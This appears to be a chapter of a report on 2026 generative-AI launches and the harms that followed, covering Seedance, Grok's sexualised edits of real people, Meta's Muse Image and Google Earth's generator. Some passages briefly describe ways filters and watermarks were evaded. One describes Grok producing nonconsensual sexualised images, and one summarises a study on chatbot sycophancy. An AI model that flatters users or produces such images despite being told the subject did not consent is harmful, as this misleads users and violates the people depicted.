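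ByteDance had planned to launch Seedance 2.0 worldwide in mid-March. On 14 March The Information reported that the company had shelved the launch, and CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026) added that engineers were working on safeguards against further violations. Two days later, Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026) confirmed the pause, citing sources close to the company. All three reports relied on unnamed people, and ByteDance seems not to have publicly committed to any conditions for resuming the launch.

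The international rollout of Seedance 2.0 resumed within a fortnight. By 26 March the model was reaching users abroad through CapCut, according to *ByteDance Deploys AI Video Generator Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. OpenAI had announced the end of Sora two days earlier. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that Seedance 2.0 was available only to paying CapCut customers, in markets that included the United States, Japan, some European countries and much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

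It seems unlikely that engineers solved in twelve days a problem that OpenAI's launch filters had failed to solve, but they had been working on it since at least mid-February, and refusing requests that name famous characters is the easier part. Limiting the model to paying customers may also have helped a little, since payment records make users easier to identify, though the same measure had proved a low barrier when ElevenLabs tried it with voice cloning.

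ByteDance did little to apply the lessons of Sora's launch to Seedance 2.0. It could have expected users to generate cartoon characters on the first day, studios to respond within the week, and a filter for famous faces to miss some of them. OpenAI had also launched with some protections worth copying, such as refusing photographs with people in them, but Seedance accepted one and generated the pictured person's voice. By February, studios and unions clearly expected every maker of video tools to ask permission before using a character or an actor. ByteDance began to meet that expectation only after the letters arrived.

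### Did the safeguards work?

On 17 August the Motion Picture Association, which had threatened ByteDance in February, signed an agreement with the company to strengthen copyright safeguards on Seedance and on Seedream, ByteDance's image generator. ByteDance said newer versions of the models included stronger protections, according to a Reuters story in Business Standard, *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) linked the added safeguards directly to the dispute.

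The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, and much of it remains vague. In *美国电影协会与字节跳动达成谅解备忘录*, a report for the Chinese technology site IT168, 钟 (2026) points out that the two sides had yet to settle what it would allow ByteDance to license, who would monitor compliance and how they would resolve disputes. Without a monitor, outsiders can best check compliance by trying the product.

*Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*, on the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru, reports on a study from that month which found that the newer Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to use the studios' intellectual property and to make deepfakes of Cruise and Pitt. The site concluded that ByteDance appeared to have kept its promise. The study is better evidence than the company's own assurances.

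The result is limited because ByteDance had most reason to fix the cases involving Cruise, Pitt and the studios' best-known characters, which had appeared in the headlines and the letters. A filter can block a list of famous names and still miss a supporting actor, or a character whom the user describes without naming. Users also look for new ways around a filter after each update, so a test in August is weak evidence of how well the filter will work in December.

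The agreement also does not address Pan's complaint. Studios negotiated it, and it concerns copyright, which protects films and their characters but not a person's face or voice. A person whose photograph a stranger uploads to Seedance still has to rely on ByteDance's decision of 10 February to suspend the feature, which the company made on its own and can reverse.

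## Grok's image editing, 2026: public outcry followed by action from regulators

Governments on several continents condemned the image editing in Grok, xAI's chatbot, and the company responded with partial limits that reporters repeatedly found inadequate. Elon Musk controlled both xAI and X, formerly Twitter, where users could call on Grok in a public post and anyone could see its answer beneath. A month later, ByteDance suspended Seedance's photograph-to-voice feature within about a day of one man's video.

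Grok had been able to generate images since August 2024, and in May 2025 reporters described people using it to undress women in photographs. In late December 2025, a new one-click Grok feature made it much easier to edit photographs on X. Users' posts served as the demo instead of a stage event, as they had with GPT-4o's flattering update. Many users altered pictures of real people, mostly women and girls, to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that some of the edited images put women in violent and humiliating scenes.

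### How many images

The earliest study covers 25 December to 1 January. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of those people presented as women (Computer Weekly, 2026). The study did not measure consent, so its figures would also include people who asked for pictures of themselves.

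The New York Times (2026) made a deliberately conservative estimate that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The largest estimate comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). Using a statistical model, it estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million sexualised men, women or children, including about 23,000 that showed children. It did not examine the original photographs or users' requests, or try to establish consent (Particle.news, *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*).

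The estimate for children is extrapolated from only about 100 images in the sample. Chance could move it by a fifth either way, to roughly 19,000 or 28,000, and misjudged ages could move it further. "Sexualised" is also not a legal category. But PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces images of child abuse, had separately found criminal imagery of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok, a finding that does not depend on sampling.

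### What the company changed

Musk first responded publicly with jokes. On 2 January he laughed at a picture Grok had made of a toaster in a bikini. He also had Grok put his head on a bikini picture of the actor Ben Affleck and called the result "perfect", according to Masnick and Bode (2026). Dupré reports that he praised X's user growth in the same period. As more reports mentioned children, he warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to TechSpot (2026). The warning left it to users to stop and did not change the product.

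Nolan (2026) reported that on 9 January Grok began telling X users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. Paying users had to give X their names and card details, which made abusers easier to trace. The limit noticeably reduced the number of explicit images in Grok's replies. But Belanger (2026), in *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing*, described how people could still edit images on X without paying, and the separate Grok app remained free. Even a complete paywall would have done little for the women in the pictures, who objected to the images themselves.

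X announced a stricter rule on 14 January, saying it had taken "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, and that the rule also covered paying subscribers. TechSpot (2026) carried reports that the block was easy to bypass. According to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026), X said Grok would stop undressing real people in jurisdictions where this is illegal, so a woman's protection could depend on where the person editing her photograph lived.

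Tests over the following months showed that the problem had shrunk but not ended. Engadget wrote that the Grok app reportedly still digitally undressed people after the announcement. In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still generated sexualised images even when they told it that the people shown had not consented. By 19 March, xAI had limited image generation on Grok's own website and app to subscribers. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that in June WIRED found such deepfakes on Grok's service. Some disappeared after WIRED asked about them.

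By October, X had gone further and blocked pornographic content in the Grok app for users with British internet addresses. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* pointed out that people could easily disguise their location.

### Governments' steps and their timing

| Date, 2026 | Governments | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers report Grok's images to prosecutors | Musk jokes about the images |
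| 5 January | Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January | By now X is warning users about illegal content |
| 9 January | Prime Minister Keir Starmer says all options are open, including a ban on X | Limits Grok's image tools on X to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
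| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Announces the block on revealing edits of real people |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok | |
| 21 January–1 February | The Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia restore access | Promises or adds safeguards |
| 26 January | The European Commission announces an investigation | |
| 3 February | French police search X's Paris offices, and Britain's data protection regulator opens investigations | |

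The company made its changes soon after official action. It introduced the paywall on the day of Ofcom's deadline, and the stricter block two days after Ofcom opened its case and within four days of the first national ban. This timing does not prove that officials caused either change, because press criticism also peaked that week. But public disgust was not limited to places where the images are illegal, so a block that applied only in those places looks more like a response to the law.

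The three Asian governments got the quickest results. They cut off the service first, then made its return conditional on safeguards, and all three had restored access within about three weeks. The Reuters test shows that the problem was still unsolved at that point.

Europe's regulators moved more slowly because they had to prove a breach. Ofcom (2026) set out what it would examine, including whether X had updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service and whether it took down illegal content quickly. If it finds a breach, Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases a court can order internet providers to block a site. Ofcom welcomed the new limits X announced but continued its investigation.

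None of the largest cases had produced a penalty by early December 2026. In October Ofcom began deciding whether X had met its legal duties. It narrowed the inquiry to illegal content and complaints after X fixed a fault that had let users see pornography without proving their age, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The EU's investigation was still open on 3 December, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none had assessed Grok and that one had rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". American officials were meanwhile pressing Europe to enforce the law less.

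In June, Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that the Grok deepfakes broke federal privacy law and that the company's changes did not go far enough (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*).

In the United States the dispute moved to the courts. Three Tennessee teenagers sued in March, and so did the city of Baltimore. In September a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*). In late November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns xAI, under consumer protection laws (Chen, 2026, *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations in these cases.

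Lawmakers also wrote rules for the whole industry. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is the best answer when the EU has not yet enforced those it already had in January.

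### The defence and the critics' answer

Musk said Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. He had a point about proportion, since one feature had led British ministers to talk about blocking a service that people use for political argument. Ofcom called such a block a significant intervention because it affects what information people in Britain can reach.

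The argument does not justify the feature, though. X could stop Grok from editing photos of real people without deleting anyone's opinions, and the company's own account posted the pictures. Ofcom also wrote that it "is not a censor". It does not tell platforms which posts to remove, and the British law does not restrict what people in other countries can see.

A narrower free-speech argument applies only to fiction. Lawyers for Jess Asato, a British MP who sued xAI over sexualised images of her, found that Grok's instructions set no limits on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes, according to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026). An adult could reasonably want that freedom for invented characters, but it does not justify making sexualised images of a real person such as Asato.

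The company also defended itself by blaming users. After Oregon and Virginia sued, X said that the people responsible had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that it had "acted promptly" to tighten them. In July xAI sued a user whom it accused of making child abuse images with Grok. Masnick and Bode noted that police have made arrests, some after reports from X. But Dupré wrote that the American clearing house for such reports has said more than 90% of xAI's were useless because they lacked key information.

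Reuters' February test is the best evidence against this defence. The reporters told Grok that the people in the pictures had not consented, and it produced the images anyway. Some users certainly evaded the filters, but the reporters got the images without doing so. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that the company regarded the missing safeguards as "a feature, not a bug", a claim about intent that his state still has to prove.

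On 14 January Musk said he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok. His statement did not address much of the outcry, which concerned minors in minimal clothing or sexual poses.

### Why this case went differently

Musk has long opposed what he sees as censorship, and he had said that Grok could allow nudity at the level of an R-rated film, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). This helps explain the first week, since Musk found the pictures funny and had little reason to stop them. It explains the second week less well, because the limits came within two weeks with no sign that his opinions had changed. His values probably affected how much pressure the company needed before it acted, but not whether it would respond to pressure at all.

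Google and Microsoft faced their critics on a network that somebody else owned. Musk owned the network where people were complaining about Grok, but the complaints still reached newspapers, parliaments and prosecutors within days. Owning X also made it easier for regulators to act, because British and EU law place duties on platforms. Regulators could open cases against X at once, while Ofcom was still working out whether xAI, as the provider of Grok, might have broken the same law. Musk's control of the platform is a better explanation for why regulators could act than for why the company resisted.

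Revenue may have made xAI slow to act. Virginia alleges that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in the images. *Le Monde* reported in March, in an article Vergnolle cites, that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. Neither claim is proven. The public evidence is that Musk celebrated the growth in users, and that the first restriction limited the disputed feature to paying subscribers. But Sora also drew its first users with material that others objected to, and OpenAI tightened its rule on characters in three days. The costs were also large. In May SpaceX told investors it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, including some over Grok. Revenue therefore cannot fully explain why xAI acted more slowly than OpenAI.

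Most of the women and children in Grok's pictures had no organisation that could negotiate for them. By contrast, OpenAI settled its dispute over Bryan Cranston with a union and talent agencies, and studios had characters it wanted to license. Charities and researchers did organise, and campaigners asked Apple and Google to remove the apps, but none of them had anything xAI wanted to buy. Being well known did not guarantee protection either. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in January, and WIRED still found a sexualised deepfake of her in June.

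This last explanation fits the dates best, because the company acted when governments, which could block the service or fine the company, took up the complaint. It also fits the geography, since some protections applied only where a government had demanded them. But film stars have agents and a union, and Grok was still hosting sexualised images of famous women in June. A counterpart therefore seems to matter only if the company needs something from it or fears what it can do.

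## Instagram and Google Earth, July 2026: two image tools withdrawn within days

xAI was still adjusting what Grok could do to photographs of real people months after the first complaints. In July 2026 Meta and Google each met an outcry over a new image feature and removed it within three days. Meta's let people make pictures of strangers from their Instagram photographs. Google's put invented scenes into satellite views in Google Earth.

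### Tagging a stranger on Instagram

On 7 July Meta launched Muse Image, the first image generator from its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Most of the uses described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) involve the user's own pictures, such as restoring an old family photo or putting a pet into a famous painting. But users of Meta's chatbot could also type the @-name of a public Instagram account, and the generator would use that account's photographs to make a new picture.

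Meta suggested using the feature for event invitations and personalised graphics, and said that people could control whether others tagged them, according to Mediaweek. The control was a setting that Meta had switched on for everyone eligible. Private accounts and users under 18 were excluded, according to FOX 5 New York's *Meta Muse Image allows public Instagram photos to be used* (2026). Any other account holder who objected had to find the setting and turn it off. Many news reports said Meta had "automatically opted in" its users, which this report calls an opt-out.

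Strangers could use Meta's chatbot to put people with public Instagram accounts in new pictures, even people who had never opened the chatbot. Meta did not notify people when someone used their likeness, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Even people who knew about the feature could have trouble opting out at first. The State of AI relayed a WIRED finding that the new wording in Instagram's settings was still reaching accounts on the afternoon of the launch, and added that opting out stopped only future images.

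Performers were among the first to object. Hannah Einbinder, an actor in the television comedy *Hacks*, used her Instagram account to urge people to turn the feature off. On 9 July the actors' union SAG-AFTRA recommended that its members "(and all Instagram users)" opt out. According to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026), the union said that anything short of "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" was unacceptable. The union had represented a member, Bryan Cranston, in its earlier negotiations with OpenAI, but this time it was also advising people outside the union.

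The talent agency CAA asked Meta to make protection "the default on Muse Image, not the exception", Tubefilter (2026) reported. Privacy groups also objected, and Public Citizen, an American consumer organisation, called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. In Australia, the independent MP Allegra Spender opted out and said she was really worried about the tool, according to AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026).

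Meta answered that the generator had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. These were worthwhile safeguards six months after the Grok scandal, but they did not address the critics' question of whether the person pictured had agreed. A birthday invitation, for example, would pass Meta's filter and still use somebody's face without permission.

Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, told Axios that the company was getting a lot of feedback and "being thoughtful" about what to do next. At 3:45 p.m. Pacific time on 10 July, three days after the launch, Meta added a note to its original post saying that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available. Wang's remark suggests that Meta had not decided to withdraw the feature before the criticism arrived, and nothing on record shows an earlier plan to remove it.

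The note also said that Meta had meant to give people control over whether others could use their public content. A setting did offer that control, but it allowed such use by default, so people who had not heard of it never made a choice. When OpenAI launched Sora nine months earlier, it required consent to use living people's likenesses, a stricter rule that Meta could have adopted.

The law firm CMS observed in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) that the technology was not particularly novel. Anyone could already save a stranger's public photograph and upload it to another generator. Meta had removed a step and, more importantly, presented the practice as normal. After the withdrawal, the union's spokesperson similarly called it unwise to offer a feature that "encouraged that behaviour" when the dangers of unauthorised digital replicas were so well known.

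### A "create image" button in Google Earth

On 30 July Google added an image generator to the web version of Google Earth, its digital globe built from satellite, aerial and 3D imagery. In *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Horowitz (2026), a product manager, told users to zoom in on a place, press "create image" and type what they wanted to see. The tool captured the view on the screen, and Google's image model, Nano Banana 2, redrew it with the changes. Horowitz suggested recreating Pompeii before the eruption, filling an empty lot in Tokyo with shops, or adding a cabin beside a lake.

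Henk van Ess, a Dutch researcher who investigates events using publicly available material, also asked the tool that day for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). NPR's reporters generated images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol flooded.

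Google first defended the tool on X, saying that it took misinformation seriously, blocked harmful topics and marked every image with SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's software can detect. Critics were not reassured, and on 31 July, a day after the launch, Google announced that it was "rolling back" the feature "while we work on implementing stronger guardrails". In the full statement, which The Map Room (2026) reprinted, the company acknowledged that people "uniquely trust" Google Earth to show them the world as it is. It said some mapping professionals had put the tool to good use, but other people were sharing screenshots that seemed to break the company's rules.

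Google had called the tool experimental on its help page. The label shows that Google was ready to change the feature, but not that it had planned to withdraw it the next day, and Google's defence of the tool on X suggests it had no such plan.

### Why a fake costs more in a record

People could forge satellite pictures before July 2026. Earlier that year somebody took a real Google Earth view of a US Navy headquarters in Bahrain, added AI-generated damage and passed it off as a strike in Qatar. The forger left the parked cars where they stood in the original. The fake drew 950,000 views before fact-checkers caught it, according to BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?*. AFP found Google's SynthID watermark in another fake from the US-Iran war (*Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*), so people were already using Google's models to make such images.

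Van Ess wrote that with the new button a forger needed only one sentence, instead of a screenshot, a second browser tab and some patience. Other image generators are also quick, so he objected mainly to where Google had put this one.

Investigators use Google Earth to check other pictures. To establish where a video was filmed, they match its rooftops, kerbs and trees to the satellite view and publish the two side by side. Van Ess told BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, that a fake made from the satellite view "inherits the credibility of the map it was born on". Such a fake will pass the investigators' check because every rooftop around the invented crater is real and in the right place, and the light and camera angle match as well.

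Google Earth is also valuable as evidence because its pictures are dated. Pixel Envy's *How to Plant a Nuclear Plant in Iran* quotes van Ess's argument that if investigators know when a satellite took a picture, they can prove when something appeared. In 2014 Russia's defence ministry published satellite images about the shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine. The investigative group Bellingcat compared them with Google Earth's dated archive and showed that they were fabricated.

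Google's best defence is that the generated images never appeared in the shared map, so this archive stayed intact. Anyone who doubted a picture of a nuclear plant in the Iranian desert could open Google Earth and find empty desert. This check works well for a building that would have taken years to construct, but badly for fakes of recent attacks, which worry investigators most. Google Earth's pictures are often not recent, and an older picture without a crater cannot rule out an attack that supposedly happened last night.

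Fakes also give people an excuse to reject real pictures. Jake Godin, a senior researcher at Bellingcat, told NPR that satellite images had been "kind of a safe bet" because they were hard to fake, and that governments would now be more likely to dismiss genuine ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) gives the example of a military accused of bombing a school, which could circulate a picture of the school undamaged or simply say that the evidence against it was fake. To show how hard fakes can be to spot, the article presents a generated Russian missile silo beside a real one and invites readers to pick the fake.

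Some of the criticism went too far. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) quoted OSINTtechnical, an X account with nearly two million followers, as writing that the tool had done "immediate, catastrophic damage" to the credibility of satellite imagery. The best-known fakes from that day were tests by researchers and reporters, who disclosed that they were tests. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies images of conflicts, did see other people inventing military positions and relabelling buildings as schools. But its suggestion that disinformation was perhaps the tool's only practical use overlooks the tool's use in planning. Geoawesome's *Google shuts down Nano Banana image generation in Google Earth* argued that residents may understand a proposed street better from a picture than from a technical drawing.

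### What the existing guardrails missed

Google had built some protections into the tool. According to its help page, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, each picture carried a visible watermark as well as the invisible one, and users could save pictures only inside their Google Earth projects, not download or share them directly. However, users could get around the download ban by taking a screenshot, and cropping it could remove the visible watermark.

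The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch* describes SynthID, the invisible watermark, as designed to survive screenshots and compression. But BOOM reported that Google's checking tool found no SynthID in van Ess's images, and that BBC Verify got Gemini to call its own fakes real. Another detector, from the company Hive, rated one of the visuals 1% likely to be AI-generated, though this is weak evidence about SynthID because Hive's detector may be looking for different signs. One researcher's tests cannot show how often the watermark fails, but they do show that a reader who followed Google's advice could have been falsely reassured, and most readers would not have checked at all.

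BBC Verify got past Google's filter for harmful topics by making its requests slightly vaguer, a problem Google could partly fix. But the filter could not catch pictures that would do harm only because of a caption someone added later. AFP's reporters, for example, generated a suspicious warehouse holding vans in the state of Georgia, according to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026). Some people might take such a picture as proof of stolen ballots, because President Trump has falsely accused Georgia of widespread election fraud, but no sensible list of banned subjects would include a warehouse with vans.

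Geoawesome proposed a different set of changes for any new version. Google could separate the creative mode from the ordinary map, put a prominent frame around every generated scene, and keep a record linking each picture to its prompt, original view and time of creation. These measures would help honest users show what was real and let anyone checking a picture look up its record, but they would not stop somebody from cropping out the frame.

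### An ending and a pause

Meta's statement sounds more final than Google's. Meta said its feature was gone and named no conditions for bringing it back, though it did not rule this out. Google's wording implies a return, and BOOM summarised the message as "we will do this again, better." Schenck (2026), in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*, reported that the company planned to restore the tool once it had stricter guardrails.

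Google's promise is also harder to check. Anyone can see whether Meta's chatbot accepts a tagged account, but Google did not say which guardrails it would add or what a new version would refuse. If the tool comes back with a slightly longer list of blocked words, Google could say it had kept its promise, and van Ess could reasonably disagree.

By early December 2026 there was no sign that either feature had returned. Meta kept the rest of Muse Image, including more than 30 effects for Instagram Stories, and planned to offer the generator to advertisers. People can still upload photographs to it, and Meta's launch post does not mention checking whether the people pictured have agreed. The withdrawal removed the shortcut and Meta's endorsement of it, but somebody might still be able to save a stranger's picture and upload it by hand. Meta has not said how many images people made during the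 three days or how many accounts they used, according to PPC Land (2026).

The same article reports that in late June, shortly before Muse Image came out, REI discovered that Meta had enrolled the outdoor retailer's advertising account in a separate AI tool without its knowledge. The tool had deformed a picture of a bicycle, and the advertisement ran on Instagram for about a week before REI's staff noticed. Meta did not say at the July launch whether advertisers would have to opt in to Muse Image.

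The November entries in the Google Earth release notes concern importing data, not generating images. But two related products do something similar with Street View, Google's ground-level photographs. One, introduced as a private preview for businesses and covering places in the United States, lets a film studio put a spaceship over the arch in New York's Washington Square Park. The other, described in Google's *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*, lets subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan turn American places into imaginary worlds, for instance by putting the Golden Gate Bridge under the sea.

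Both products came out before the Google Earth tool, so neither is the withdrawn feature under a new name. They also reach fewer people, and an image of a bridge surrounded by schools of fish is unlikely to fool anyone. Still, Google's July statement covered only Google Earth, and the company did not promise to keep generated scenes out of its other mapping products.

Google's history suggests that the tool may return. The Next Web pointed out that Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people in 2024, after Gemini produced historically inaccurate ones, and later rebuilt the safeguards.

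### The EU's rules on labelling

Stan (2026) noted in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that labelling AI-generated content became a legal duty in the European Union two days after Google withdrew its tool. The duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, which also requires chatbots and automated callers to disclose that they are machines. The labelling duty has two main parts, which apply to different people.

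Article 50(2) requires providers, in these cases Meta and Google, to mark the images, audio, video and text their systems generate in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that the content is artificial. The marking must be effective, reliable and robust as far as is technically feasible. The duty does not cover tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input.

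Under Article 50(4), deployers, meaning people and organisations that use an AI system in their work, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines deepfakes more broadly than usual, to include images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. If a work is evidently artistic or satirical, deployers need only disclose the deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work.

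Both duties apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May that generators on the market by that date would have until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Muse Image and the Google Earth generator came out in July, so they would have had the extra time.

The marking rule would have applied to Google Earth's generator, which Google offered worldwide. Google already used SynthID, a machine-readable watermark, so the dispute would have been over whether it was robust enough, and van Ess's failed checks would have been relevant evidence. The visible-disclosure rule would have bound a newspaper or an estate agent that published a realistic fake, because the definition covers both "places" and "events". A private person who posts a fake image of a crater for fun is not a deployer under the Act, which exempts personal, non-professional use. Someone determined to deceive would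 also have little reason to obey the rule.

The labelling rules barely address the objection to Meta's feature. It is unclear whether Meta applied the same default in the EU. If it did, a clearly labelled picture of the florist, made by a stranger from her Instagram photographs, could satisfy Article 50, because the article protects viewers from mistaking the picture for a real one but does not require anyone to ask the person shown. She would have to rely on other laws, such as those on personal data or likeness, or on a company's decision to make the feature opt-in.

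## What the companies failed to foresee

The companies in these cases had often tested their products or built in safeguards, but mostly with the user in mind. When Meta let strangers use its chatbot to turn Instagram photographs into new pictures, many of the people with reason to object had never used the chatbot. The table lists whom each launch harmed or offended and what the company had tested or guarded against, as far as the public record shows. It includes a dispute over Google's Gemini chatbot in February 2024.

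| Case | Who was harmed or offended | What the company had tested or guarded against |
|---|---|---|
| Duplex, 2018 | Workers who answered the calls | How natural the speech sounded and whether the system could finish its task |
| Bing, 2023 | Users in long or personal chats | Accuracy, security and "responsible AI" issues, with public trials in several markets |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Users who got inaccurate or offensive pictures | Violent or sexual images, real people, and a lack of variety in the people shown |
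| Sky, 2024 | An actress who had refused to take part | Not published |
| Recall, 2024 | Users, and people whose messages appeared on their screens | Not published |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users, especially vulnerable ones | Skills, personality, safety and users' approval, but not sycophancy |
| GPT-4o's removal, August 2025 | Users who were attached to it or relied on it for work | Not published, though OpenAI had usage figures |
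| Sora 2, 2025 | Studios, actors and the families of dead celebrities | Sexual, violent, extremist and political content, self-harm, and the use of likenesses |
| Seedance 2.0, 2026 | People with a lot of footage online, studios and actors | Not published |
| Grok's image editing, 2026 | Women and children in photographs | Not published |
| Muse Image, 2026 | People with public Instagram accounts | Tests not published; filters for violent, sexual or defamatory images |
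| Google Earth, 2026 | Investigators and others who rely on its pictures | Tests not published; a filter for harmful topics, and watermarks |

The last column has many gaps because companies rarely describe their tests in detail unless they are explaining a failure. A filter also shows that a company had thought of a danger, but not that anyone had checked how well the filter worked. The evidence on what testing missed is best for the GPT-4o update and Sora 2, and there is almost none for Seedance and Grok.

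### Harm to people who were not using the product

In most of these cases the injured person was a third party. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 499 generative AI incidents from two public databases. Two researchers recorded whom each incident had harmed, how, and what had gone wrong. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not chosen to use the system, such as the unknowing subject of a deepfake. By contrast, an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found that the harm usually fell on users.

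The databases probably exaggerate the pattern, because journalists like stories about deepfakes, while slow harms, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, have no single event to report. Still, the difference between the two analyses makes sense, because a system that produces pictures, voices and video can imitate anyone.

The most common cause was malicious use, in 198 of the incidents. The researchers attributed only six to a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use. That may be an undercount, because people working from public reports can rarely know what a developer anticipated. But malicious uses are often the easiest to predict. For example, companies could have guessed without any research that some people would use an image editor to undress women.

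Ordinary user testing cannot measure these harms. If a company asks a hundred people whether they enjoy making pictures of their friends, it does not hear from the friends, who may feel differently.

Duplex shows that it is not enough to include third parties in a test. The system had phoned real businesses before the demo, and the responses of people like the salon worker helped Google improve it, but nobody seems to have asked for their opinion. Leviathan and Matias described user studies of how the calls sounded, but no study of whether the people who answered minded not being told they were talking to a computer. Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex's Chatter Is Not Quite Human* raised the question of whether Google should have been testing its AI on people who did not know.

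OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of *red-teaming*, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, for any of these launches. External testers tried to defeat Sora's filters and get it to produce banned material, including sexual content, extremism, violence and political persuasion. They also tested its rules on young people and on likenesses. In an automated test that OpenAI built from thousands of adversarial prompts, the filters caught 98.4% of the sexual content that used somebody's likeness and 95.1% of the violence and gore.

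The system card does not list copyrighted characters among the subjects testers covered, although OpenAI's opt-out rule made such characters almost certain to appear. The published scores also have no category for harmless-looking videos of real people who had not agreed to appear. A filter could have scored perfectly in every published category and still allowed Bryan Cranston's selfie with Michael Jackson, which was not sexual, violent or extremist. OpenAI may have privately measured how well it blocked such videos, since its testers did look at likenesses.

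### Longer and more personal use

With Bing and GPT-4o, the people affected were the users themselves, who used the chatbots in ways the tests had hardly covered. In its post on Bing's first week, Microsoft mentioned with some surprise that a few chats had lasted two hours. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

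Asking these users whether they were satisfied would not have been enough. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in all. In one, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most outside readers thought they were in the wrong, and read a chatbot's reply that either took their side or did not. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

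The flattered participants became surer that they were right. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. But they rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again. The experiments measured people's stated intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they later apologised. The ratings are still worrying for a company choosing between two versions of a chatbot, because they favoured the version that gave worse advice.

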